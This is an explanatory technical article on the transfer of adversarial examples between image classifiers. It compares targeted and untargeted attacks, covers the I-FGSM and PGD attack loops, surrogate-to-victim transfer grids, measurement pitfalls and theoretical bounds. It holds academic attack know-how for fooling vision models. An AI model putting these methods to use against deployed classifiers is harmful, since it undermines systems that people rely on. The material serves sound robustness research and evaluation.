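# Targeted and untargeted transfer of adversarial examples, and how transfer rates are measured

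## Adversarial examples, transfer and the two kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. A person sees the same object in the altered picture, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now gives a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They added faint changes to randomly chosen photographs and got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label them all "ostrich".

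The same paper also reported that altered images made against one network often caused errors in others, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on entirely separate data. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker can prepare an image on a model they own and use it against one they have never seen. It also needs explaining, since nobody trained those networks to make the same mistakes.

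An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker picked in advance. Untargeted attacks transfer far more often than targeted ones.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel, and each number runs from 0 to 255. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label it can assign. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. The predicted label for an image x, written f(x), is the one with the highest probability.

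Suppose a toy classifier with three labels is given a photograph of a dog, and its logits are 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "ostrich". The corresponding probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

Training and attacks both use a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits a given label. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that label: L(x, y) = −ln p(y | x). For the dog photograph, the loss is 0.14 if y is "dog" and 4.14 if y is "ostrich".

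### How large a change is

The perturbation is whatever the attacker adds to the original image. Suppose four pixel values of 120, 64, 200 and 33 become 136, 48, 208 and 33, so that the changes are +16, −16, +8 and 0. Three measures of size are common:

- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, here 16.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(256 + 256 + 64 + 0) = 24.
- The root mean square deviation (RMSD) is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values, 24/√4 = 12. It gives the typical change per pixel value.

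A perturbation budget, written ε, is a cap on one of these, most often the L∞ norm. Papers write "16/255" because they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. The RMSD cannot exceed the L∞ norm, and equals it only when every value moves by the same amount. This makes some well-known results hard to compare. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran the first extensive transfer study on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 labels. Their main single-model perturbations had an average RMSD of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than a budget of 16/255 can produce.

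None of these measures closely matches human perception. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used the standard norms but acknowledged that no distance metric captures perceptual similarity perfectly. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) notes that images within the same L∞ budget can still differ substantially in visual quality. A budget is therefore best treated as a rule for comparing attacks, since it doesn't guarantee that people won't notice the changes.

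Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score grows by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. With ε at 16/255, m at 0.001 and n at 150,528, the increase is about 9.4, enough to overturn the toy classifier's lead of 4 for "dog" over "ostrich". Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by only about 0.02 if all the weights are equally large. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

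### Two goals, one algorithm

Write x for the original image, y for its true label, x' for the altered image and t for the target class, the wrong label that a targeted attack tries to produce. The two goals are:

- untargeted: f(x') ≠ y, with ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε
- targeted: f(x') = t, where t ≠ y, with ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Both kinds of attack assume that the model classifies the original image correctly, f(x) = y, because otherwise it is already wrong without an attack. Any image that meets the targeted goal also meets the untargeted one. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any of the 999 incorrect labels, while a targeted attack needs the one label the attacker chose.

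The workhorse for both goals is a short loop. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced it as the basic iterative method, and it now usually goes by I-FGSM, for iterative fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it under the name projected gradient descent (PGD), with random starting points. It runs like this:

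1. Start from the original image (I-FGSM) or from a random point within the budget (PGD).
2. Feed the current image to the model and compute the loss, using the true label y for an untargeted attack and the target class t for a targeted one.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move.
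4. Keep only the sign of each gradient, plus or minus, and move each pixel value by a small step α. An untargeted attack moves with the sign, to raise the loss. A targeted attack moves against it, to lower the loss.
5. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from its original, or outside the range 0 to 255.
6. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

In symbols, with "clip" standing for step 5:

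- untargeted: x'ₖ₊₁ = clip( x'ₖ + α · sign ∇ₓL(x'ₖ, y) )
- targeted: x'ₖ₊₁ = clip( x'ₖ − α · sign ∇ₓL(x'ₖ, t) )

Kurakin and his co-authors changed each pixel value by 1 per step, and their rule gave 20 steps at ε = 16. Untargeted and targeted attacks now usually use different settings. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks more than a hundred attacks, uses steps of 1.6/255 at a budget of 16/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

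The two update rules differ in their sign and in the label used in the loss, and the label accounts for most of the difference in their effects. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to a label's logit is that label's probability, minus 1 if it is the label used in the loss. On the dog photograph, an untargeted attack therefore starts by pushing "dog" down with weight 0.133, "cat" up with weight 0.117 and "ostrich" up with weight 0.016. It pushes towards "cat" about seven times as hard as towards "ostrich" because "cat" was already the runner-up. A targeted attack aimed at "ostrich" pushes "ostrich" up with weight 0.984 and pushes both of the others down.

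The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says that an untargeted attack undoes training, while a targeted attack resembles further training on the image x with a false label t. Kurakin's group had already noticed that untargeted attacks on ImageNet tend to produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. To get more interesting mistakes, they targeted the label that the network rated least likely, so that it might mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

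The loop is very reliable on the model that supplies the gradients. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Success rates near 100% are normal for networks with no special defence.

### Surrogates, victims and the two transfer rates

The loop needs gradients, and gradients need access to the model's weights. In a transfer attack the attacker runs the loop on a surrogate model, whose weights they have, and then feeds the finished images to a victim model. Nothing about the victim enters the calculation. (Many papers call the victim the "target model", which invites confusion with the target class.)

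Write f_v for the victim. Two rates then summarise a batch of adversarial examples:

- The untargeted transfer rate is the share for which f_v(x') ≠ y.
- The targeted transfer rate is the share for which f_v(x') = t.

The white-box success rate is measured the same way, but on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues call the targeted transfer rate the "matching rate". For untargeted attacks, they report the victim's accuracy on the adversarial examples, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

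The same targeted examples can yield a targeted or an untargeted transfer rate, depending on whether the experimenter counts only the chosen label or every error. Szegedy and colleagues set up their attack as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, but they counted every error when they tested the examples on other networks. Their figures for handwritten digits also show that transfer need not be symmetric. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate on one with two layers of 100, while examples made on the smaller network caused only 6.6% on the larger.

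### Why shared features would make attacks transfer

Transfer also interests people who study representations, the patterns that a network extracts from its data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the idea a precise form for the case of two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature g is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. How "furry" an image looks could be one. The definitions run as follows:

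- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label: the average of y · g(x) is at least some ρ > 0.
- It is robust if it stays useful under the worst allowed perturbation: the average of the lowest reachable value of y · g(x + δ) is at least some γ > 0.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and fails the second for every γ, even zero.

Suppose y · g(x) averages 0.3 across a dataset, and a perturbation within the budget can lower it by 0.5 on every image. The feature helps on ordinary images, but under attack the average falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong label.

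Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, robust or not. Two networks trained on samples from the same source are therefore likely to rely on many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that flips those features for one network should flip them for the other. If that is right, researchers can use transfer to probe what two networks have in common without inspecting the internals of either. Ilyas and his co-authors supported this account with training experiments. They also noted that adversarial examples can have other causes, and Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed some that exploit no non-robust features.

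A targeted transfer rate is stronger evidence of a shared feature than an equally high untargeted rate. Many things can make a classifier give a wrong answer, but it is much harder to see how a second network would choose the attacker's target label by accident.

### The gap, and what can distort it

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both rates under closely matched conditions in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They used 500 images that every model in the comparison labelled correctly, a budget of 16/255, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, as the surrogate. They attacked with OPS, a strong recent method that computes its gradients over many randomly altered copies of the image. The attack succeeded on the surrogate about 100% of the time for both goals. On three victims of other designs, the untargeted transfer rate averaged 71.9% and the targeted rate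 11.7%.

Rates like these can differ widely between studies, even for the same attack. In the other 2026 study, Wang, Ge and colleagues also ran OPS from a ResNet-50 at 16/255. They got an untargeted transfer rate of 96.3% on a Swin transformer, which processes an image in patches, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues got 67.2% on their Swin transformer. The two studies used the same attack, budget and surrogate architecture, but different image sets and possibly different trained weights.

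The size of the budget can matter even more. At 4/255 the 71.9% falls to 14.3%. A large perturbation may work partly by damaging the picture, which would hurt any classifier, whether or not it shares features with the surrogate. To help separate the two effects, Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend testing at a small budget or with a targeted goal, which general damage is less likely to meet. Another check is to compare the attack with random noise of the same size. The surrogate also matters. Plain PGD averaged 6.2% from the ordinary ResNet-50 and 78.5% from a Swin transformer trained on adversarial examples.

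The victim model's own errors can also be mistaken for transfer. In the 2013 digit experiments, a heavily simplified classifier had a 22.7% error rate on one set of adversarial examples, but it already got 21.2% of its training images wrong. Restricting the test to images that every model labels correctly removes the problem, but not every study does this.

Other choices receive less attention. The number of steps can favour targeted or untargeted attacks, and so can the choice of target class, since a label close to the true one is easier to reach than a remote one. Papers differ in what they count as success and in which images they include in the denominator. A new attack may look strong because the paper compares it with a weak baseline, or because it computes many gradients per step where the baseline computes one. The file format can also matter. Some studies test images stored as unrounded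 decimals, but a real attacker would have to save them as PNG or JPG files, which round the pixel values and can erase part of the perturbation.

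## Tests between pairs of image classifiers

Researchers usually measure transfer by using each of several classifiers as a surrogate for all the others. They generate a batch of adversarial examples on each model, run every batch through every model, and record the results in a table with surrogates as rows and victims as columns. The diagonal shows the white-box success rates. Each of the other cells shows the transfer rate from one surrogate to one victim, so five models give 20 transfer rates and eighteen give 306.

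Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, filled grids like this with untargeted transfer rates for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with ten labels. They split the training images into five parts and trained five models of the same kind, one on each part. At least 49% of the adversarial examples transferred between any two of the neural networks, and more than 94% between any two logistic regressions, which are much simpler linear models. Another grid covers transfer between different kinds of model. Its rows are harder to compare because the perturbations made on a decision tree were less than a tenth the size of those made on a neural network.

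### The ImageNet grids of 2016

Liu and colleagues applied the same design to ImageNet and filled in the grid twice, once with untargeted examples and once with targeted ones. Their models were three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all prominent architectures from 2014 and 2015. They drew 100 images at random from those that all five models labelled correctly. For each image, they picked by hand a target class with a very different meaning from the true label, such as "sea lion" for a pug or "hamster" for broccoli.

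Their main attack is a slight variation on the I-FGSM loop that runs for 100 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel value to its recent gradients. The untargeted version minimises −ln(1 − p(y | x')), which falls as the true label becomes less probable. The targeted version minimises the usual cross-entropy for the target class. Neither version has a perturbation budget, so the size of the change depends on Adam's learning rate. A learning rate of 4 produced the RMSD of about 23.

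In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of untargeted examples that the victim mislabelled. The second is the percentage of targeted examples that it labelled as the target class.

| Surrogate ↓ / Victim → | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 2 | 82 / 1 | 81 / 1 | 89 / 1 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 / 3 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 3 | 79 / 2 | 88 / 1 |
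| ResNet-50 | 77 / 4 | 80 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 1 | 82 / 1 |
| VGG-16 | 78 / 2 | 83 / 1 | 83 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 / 1 | 62 / 1 | 66 / 0 | 81 / 1 | 100 / 100 |

Between different models, 61% to 95% of the untargeted examples fooled the victim, with an average of about 80%. The targeted rates ran from 0% to 4% and averaged 1.55%, or 31 successes in 2,000 tests. Larger perturbations did not raise the targeted average, which was 1.5% with a higher learning rate and an RMSD of about 31. The highest rate for any pair in that setting was 5%.

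The diagonal cells show how often an attack succeeds on the surrogate itself, which affects how to interpret the transfer rates in the other cells. Liu and colleagues also tried a faster attack that computes the gradient once and takes a single large step. Its untargeted examples transferred slightly better than Adam's, at about 82%. Its targeted examples produced the target class on other models only 0% to 2% of the time, but they succeeded only 1% of the time on the surrogate, so there was almost nothing to transfer. The Adam attack's targeted examples did succeed on the surrogate, so their low rates on other models reflect a failure to transfer.

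### How precise the cells are

A hundred images is not many for measuring a rate near zero. Take a cell with 2 hits. If the true rate is p, the chance of 2 hits or fewer is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ + 4,950p²(1 − p)⁹⁸.

The chance of 2 hits or fewer drops to 2.5% when the true rate, p, rises to about 7%, and the chance of 2 hits or more drops to 2.5% when p falls to about 0.24%. The 95% range for the true rate after 2 hits is therefore roughly 0.2% to 7%. The range for 0 hits is 0% to 3.6%, and for 4 hits it is 1.1% to 9.9%.

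The gap between untargeted and targeted transfer rates is clear despite this uncertainty, since even the lowest untargeted rate, 61%, has a range of 51% to 71%. But the uncertainty is too large for most comparisons among the targeted rates. For example, the 4% from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 and the 0% from GoogLeNet to ResNet-50 could easily come from the same underlying rate. Pooling results across model pairs helps, but less than it would if the tests were independent, because they all use the same 100 images.

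Liu and colleagues also used a looser criterion, counting a targeted attack as successful if the target class was among the victim's five highest-scoring labels. The average targeted rate then rises to 4.35%, with 8.5% between ResNets and 2.6% for all other pairs. The untargeted rates for the same two groups hardly differ, at 81% and 79%. Networks of one family may therefore share something that the untargeted rate doesn't reflect.

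### Neither a cause nor a ceiling

These grids show that the gap existed for the attacks and models of 2016, but not why. Two possible causes would produce the same table. The models may have overlapped little in the regions they assign to a remote target class. Or an attack run on a single surrogate may adapt too closely to that model's quirks, in which case a better attack would find perturbations that work on both models.

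A low transfer rate for one attack also doesn't limit what other attacks can achieve. Liu and colleagues raised the targeted rate to at least 10% by attacking four surrogates at once. Plain attacks from one surrogate still transfer poorly in later tests. At a budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues got a targeted rate of 0.0% with PGD from a ResNet-50 on all three of their victims. With the newer OPS, they reached 20.2% on one of the three, a ConvNeXt-B.

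Targeted transfer was already common in at least one setting in 2016. Liu and colleagues described their study as the first of whether target labels transfer, but Carlini and Wagner had included a small test of this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* a few months earlier. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models, each on half of the training data. Their attack continued until the target class's logit exceeded every other logit by a chosen margin, κ. As κ rose from 0 to 20, the transfer rate rose to nearly 100% for both targeted and untargeted attacks. This test was much easier than one on ImageNet because it had only ten labels, the two models were very similar, and the perturbation had no size limit. Still, the gap between targeted and untargeted transfer rates clearly depends on the task and the attack.

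### Larger grids and one-way transfer

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, extended the design to 18 ImageNet models from seven families, using 1,000 images. They ran several attacks, including I-FGSM, and set the target class to either a random label or the one the model rated least likely. Transfer rates were again much higher for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones.

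Their targeted percentages are not directly comparable to the 2016 ones. They counted a targeted success whenever the target class was among the victim's top five labels, a criterion that nearly triples the average in Liu's grid. But they divided by all the examples made on a surrogate, including those that failed on the surrogate itself, which lowers the rate.

The untargeted percentages also have problems. Su and colleagues left out images that the model they attacked directly already mislabelled, but apparently not those that the victim mislabelled, and their smallest network gets 58.5% of ordinary ImageNet images wrong. They repeated part of the study on the 327 images that all 18 models got right, but for that subset they report the size of perturbation needed to fool each model, not transfer. The perturbations were also very large. The main I-FGSM grid uses a budget of 0.3 on a scale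 from 0 to 1, or about 77/255, nearly five times the 16/255 common today. Because the models take images of different sizes, Su and colleagues cropped some adversarial examples and put a white border around others, and either change alone could alter a victim's answer.

Differences between the two directions of one pair are harder to explain by such choices. Examples made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, while examples made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to the VGG networks. Liu's untargeted transfer rates were also uneven, at 89% from ResNet-152 to GoogLeNet and 61% from GoogLeNet to ResNet-152. More recently, Wang and colleagues tested transfer between four networks that had all been trained on adversarial examples. PGD examples at 4/255 transferred from ConvNeXt-B to ResNet-50 6.8% of the time, and from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B 1.4% of the time.

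The transfer rate between two models differs by direction, so it must depend not only on what they have in common but also on how well the surrogate's examples transfer in general and how easily the victim makes mistakes. GoogLeNet is the weakest surrogate in Liu's grid, with an average untargeted rate of 67.5%, and the easiest victim, at 88.5%. Random noise of similar size also fooled it more often than it fooled the other four models. A high untargeted rate on GoogLeNet is therefore weak evidence that it shares features with the surrogate. Comparing several surrogates on one victim, or several victims with one surrogate, is more informative.

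Su and colleagues also concluded from their grids that adversarial examples transfer mostly between networks of the same family. With untargeted I-FGSM, transfer rates were close to 100% between ResNets of different depths, among DenseNets, and between the two VGG networks, while rates to other families could be much lower. They suggested that an attacker could use this pattern to work out which family an unknown model belongs to. Liu's untargeted rates show almost no such effect among the ResNets, so the effect may depend on the attack.

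The other conclusion, that VGG networks make the best surrogates, has not held up as a general rule. VGG-16 only ties with ResNet-152 in Liu's untargeted grid, and *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which tested commercial platforms, did not find this advantage. Where VGG networks do transfer better, it may be because later designs build on their simple stack of convolutions.

A surrogate's training can matter as much as its design. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, prepared 36 architectures in two versions, one with standard training and one trained on adversarial examples. They judged a full 72 × 72 grid impractical, so they tested 8 surrogates against 16 victims on 2,000 images. They measured only untargeted transfer, at a budget of 16/255. Adversarially trained victims averaged 48.1% accuracy on examples from standard surrogates and 13.2% on examples from adversarially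 trained surrogates of the same four architectures. Some of the errors predate the attack, because the images were sampled at random and the victims did not label all of them correctly. Those errors cannot explain the difference, since the victims and original images were the same in both cases.

Only some pairs of classifiers show one-way transfer. In the medical-image grids of *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), convolutional networks such as ResNets showed a clear asymmetry, whereas every pair of vision transformers had a transfer rate between 91.1% and 93.4%.

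### Transfer counted image by image

Each cell in a grid is an average over images, so its value could come from a mixture of images that nearly always transfer and images that almost never do. To check, Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, used one surrogate and trained 100 victims with the same architecture and data, differing only in their random starting weights. They made 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 MNIST images and recorded the share of the 100 victims that each example fooled. They repeated the experiment with 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels.

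Katzir and Elovici count a transfer as targeted when the victim gives the same wrong label as the surrogate. On MNIST, the average example fooled 8% of the victims, and 2% of the victims gave the surrogate's wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 36% and 23%, so the untargeted rate was about 1.6 times the targeted rate, compared with about 50 times in Liu's ImageNet grids. The smaller ratio is unsurprising because CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels for each image and the victims were so similar to the surrogate.

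Much of the variation was between images. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the untargeted rate was 0.18 across all examples but averaged only 0.02 among examples made from the same image. On CIFAR-10, the two figures were 0.45 and 0.19. Testing a few more images therefore improves an estimate of the rate more than testing many more perturbations of the same image. Two studies can also get different rates for the same pair of models just because they used different images.

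An image that transfers well to one kind of victim may not transfer well to another. When Katzir and Elovici replaced the MNIST victims with 100 random forests, which combine many decision trees, the average transfer rate rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Individual examples' transfer rates on the two kinds of victim were only weakly correlated (0.24).

The surrogate's starting weights also affected which examples transferred. On CIFAR-10, Katzir and Elovici trained a second surrogate from different starting weights and repeated the attack with identical settings. Matching examples from the two surrogates had the same outcome about 80% of the time, but mostly because both failed. When they excluded examples that fooled no victim, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted transfer and 14% for targeted transfer.

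Katzir and Elovici concluded that an attacker cannot practically predict whether an example will fool a particular victim without knowing the victim's parameters, and that transfer is little use to anyone who cannot risk a failed attempt. Their evidence does not support so broad a conclusion, because their attack searches along the edge of the region where the surrogate gives the correct label and ends with an image barely outside it. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST test, examples that only just fooled the surrogate transferred worst. An attacker who needed reliability would move the image further past the edge and accept a larger perturbation.

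## Why a chosen wrong label is harder to transfer

Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted transfer rate for any one batch of adversarial examples cannot exceed the untargeted rate, whatever the attack, model or dataset.

The rule doesn't determine how large the gap between the targeted and untargeted rates is, and the two can be equal. They are always equal when there are only two labels, because the only wrong label is the target class. The rule also doesn't cover comparisons between different batches. Liu and colleagues compared targeted examples with a separate set of untargeted ones, so the targeted set could in principle have done better.

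### The chance level

The targeted transfer rate is the product of two quantities:

P(target class) = P(wrong) × P(target class | wrong)

The last term is the share of the victim's wrong answers that match the target class. Suppose a victim mislabels 80% of a batch of ImageNet examples. If those errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, one in 999 would match the target, and the targeted rate would be 0.8/999, or about 0.08%. An observed rate of 2% is low, but it is about 25 times as high as an even spread would give.

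The low rates of 2016 therefore don't show that the attacks had no targeted effect on other models. Even if the victim models had mislabelled every targeted example, only 0.1% would have received the target label if the errors were spread evenly across the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues found an average of 1.55%, about 15 times as high.

In practice, errors are not spread evenly across labels. A photograph of a dog starts out much closer to other breeds than to "ostrich", and models wrongly assign some labels to all kinds of images. When Liu and colleagues made untargeted examples on VGG-16, each of the five models labelled 7% to 15% of them "jigsaw puzzle". An attacker who had chosen "jigsaw puzzle" as the target for every image could have claimed a targeted rate of about 12% on ResNet-101, even if the targeting had no effect.

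If the experimenter draws each target class at random from the 999 wrong labels, the chance that a wrong answer matches the target is exactly one in 999, however lopsided the errors are. (If q(j) is the probability that a wrong answer is label j, the chance is the sum of q(j)/999 over all j, and the q(j) add up to 1.) With hand-picked targets, the chance level could be higher or lower. It was probably lower for Liu's targets, which had very different meanings from the true labels. An experimenter can estimate the chance level by scoring each of the victim's answers against the target class of a different image.

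### What lies beyond the boundary

For each image, Liu and colleagues also computed the gradient direction on each of their five models, and then the cosine of the angle between each pair of directions. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The averages ran from 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular.

That seems hard to reconcile with untargeted transfer rates of around 80%, but the large perturbations partly explain it. Liu's one-step attack moved an image by an RMSD of about 23 along the surrogate's gradient, which at a cosine of 0.02 also moves it by about 0.5 along the victim's gradient. This is less than the 1.2 to 1.6 at which Liu's attack with the smallest perturbations fooled each model directly, though that attack did not search for the smallest change that would work. Gradient alignment may therefore explain some of the untargeted transfer,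 but probably not all of it.

The boundaries around the true class were much better aligned across models. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and plotted the label that each of five models gave at every point of a plane through it. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random perpendicular direction. Every model gave the correct label only in a central patch, and the edges of the five patches nearly coincided. A perturbation that moves the image out of one model's patch will usually move it out of the others' as well, and an untargeted attack succeeds on any model whose patch the image has left.

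Outside the patch, the models' predictions agreed less. Along VGG-16's gradient, "orange" was the first wrong label on all three ResNets, but further out even the ResNets' labels differed. For each model, the plane contained only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels. This helps explain why one-step targeted attacks usually fail even on the surrogate, but not why the targeted examples from the 100-step attack so rarely transferred.

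In another plot of the same photograph, one axis pointed towards a targeted example made on four models at once, leaving out ResNet-101. The regions where those four models gave the target class lined up well. ResNet-101 also had such a region, with nearly the same centre but a much smaller area, so the target class was reachable but easier to miss. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes the same difficulty, in which a direction that leads to the target class on one model may miss it on another because the regions differ in shape and extent. Liu's plots cover one photograph, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how common it is.

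### Counting the ways out

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many independent directions lead out of the true class in both of two models, for untargeted attacks only. A perturbation of a given length raises the loss most when it points along the gradient. If a fraction α of that maximum rise is enough to cause an error, and the loss is roughly linear, then the largest number of mutually perpendicular perturbations of that length that all cause an error is 1/α², rounded down. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared shares of the gradient along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so k directions with a share of at least α each require kα² ≤ 1. If a fifth of the maximum is enough, there are 25 such directions.

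On two fully connected networks for handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of them also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the victim 89% of the time. On two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only 2 of them also fooled the victim. The perturbations had an L2 norm of up to 5, which at this image size is an RMSD of up to about 46 on the 0 to 255 scale.

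When both models were fully connected networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the two models' boundaries were only 0.32 apart. A perturbation of length 5 goes past both boundaries.

The same formula suggests that a targeted attack has fewer directions available on each model. If reaching a remote target class takes twice the change in loss that leaving the true class does, and the gradient is equally steep, α doubles and the number of directions falls to a quarter, from 44 to 11. The two models are then less likely to have a direction in common.

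Tramèr and colleagues also proved that some transfer is unavoidable under certain conditions. Take a task with two classes and shift every image from the average of its own class towards the average of the other. Treat each model as a linear classifier that works on features of the image. The shift fools the model with non-zero probability if two conditions hold:

- The classifier's weights point roughly along the difference between the class averages in feature space.
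- The features turn the shift in pixels into a large enough shift along that difference, without too much movement in other directions.

The experiment used models trained to tell 3s from 7s. The shift cut accuracy from at least 98% to 39% for a linear model, 51% for a quadratic one and 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network, which did not meet the condition on features, was still 76% accurate. Because the task has only two labels, the theorem applies equally to targeted and untargeted transfer and cannot explain the gap between them.

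Two models can both be easy to fool without adversarial examples transferring between them. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering images of the digits 3 and 7 so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model relies on it. Small perturbations still fooled each model, but those made for one no longer worked on the other. Without the pattern, more than 60% had transferred.

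### Bounds from gradients and smoothness

Several papers have tried to bound transfer rates mathematically. *TRS* (2021), which proposed a way to train groups of models with fewer shared weaknesses, has an upper and a lower bound for targeted attacks. The upper bound assumes that both models' loss gradients have a length of at most B, and that they change by at most β per unit of distance in the image. A small β means a smooth model. If the perturbation has an L2 norm of at most ε, then

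P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on clean images, and S is the largest cosine between their gradients for any image and label. The symbol ℓ stands for the lowest loss that either model has for the target class on any clean image.

The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. A perturbation that has to work on both models does best by pointing midway between the two gradients, which keeps that share of its effect on each model. If the gradients are perpendicular, the share is 71%. But an attacker who can see only the surrogate will follow the surrogate's gradient, which in this case has no effect on the victim, to a first approximation. So a perturbation that works on both models may exist even though the attacker has no way to find it.

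The bound is also lower for more remote target classes. For the dog photograph in the introduction, the loss was 2.14 for "cat" and 4.14 for "ostrich". Suppose no image has a lower loss for either class, the clean losses are 0.1 each, εB is 1, βε² is 0.1 and the gradients are perpendicular. The transfer rate is then at most about 60% for "cat" and 9% for "ostrich".

The lower bound rises as the gradients become more alike. Its proof approximates the loss with a Taylor expansion, rewrites the gradient terms as a cosine, and uses Markov's inequality to turn an average into a probability. For an attack that always succeeds on the surrogate, it is

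P(transfer) ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂ − (ε + c₁)/(ε + c₂) − ε√(2 − 2S′)/(ε + c₂)

where η₁ and η₂ are the clean error rates and S′ is the smallest cosine between the gradients. The constants c₁ and c₂ compare the losses before and after the attack, with the largest value over all images for the surrogate and the smallest for the victim. This guarantee is very weak. If the two models are identical, c₁ cannot be smaller than c₂, so the first fraction is at least 1 and the bound is zero or less, even though every example transfers.

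*TRS* also notes that perpendicular gradients do not rule out transfer. Two jagged boundaries can run close together while the gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, which may be what Liu measured.

Neither formula contains the number of classes, so any gap between targeted and untargeted transfer in such formulas must come from quantities such as ℓ, the loss for the target class. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) and *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) use bounds of this kind for untargeted attacks and treat the targeted case as analogous.

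### Bounds from disagreement between models

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, took a different approach. Their bound, which underlies an attack called M3D, has this form:

error on victim ≤ error on surrogate + largest disagreement between models + a minor term

An "error" here is a failure to produce the target class. If the victim makes an error, either the surrogate does too or the two models disagree. The attacker cannot measure disagreement with an unknown victim, so Zhao and colleagues replace it with the largest disagreement between any two classifiers that do well on the task. They assume that the surrogate and the victim are both such classifiers. The minor term covers the error from using a finite sample. If the attack fails on the surrogate 2% of the time and no two good classifiers disagree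 on more than 30% of the examples, the targeted transfer rate is at least about 68%.

Disagreement between the models matters less to an untargeted attacker. If the surrogate labels an altered image of a dog "ostrich" and the victim labels it "cat", a targeted attack on "ostrich" has failed, but an untargeted attack has succeeded.

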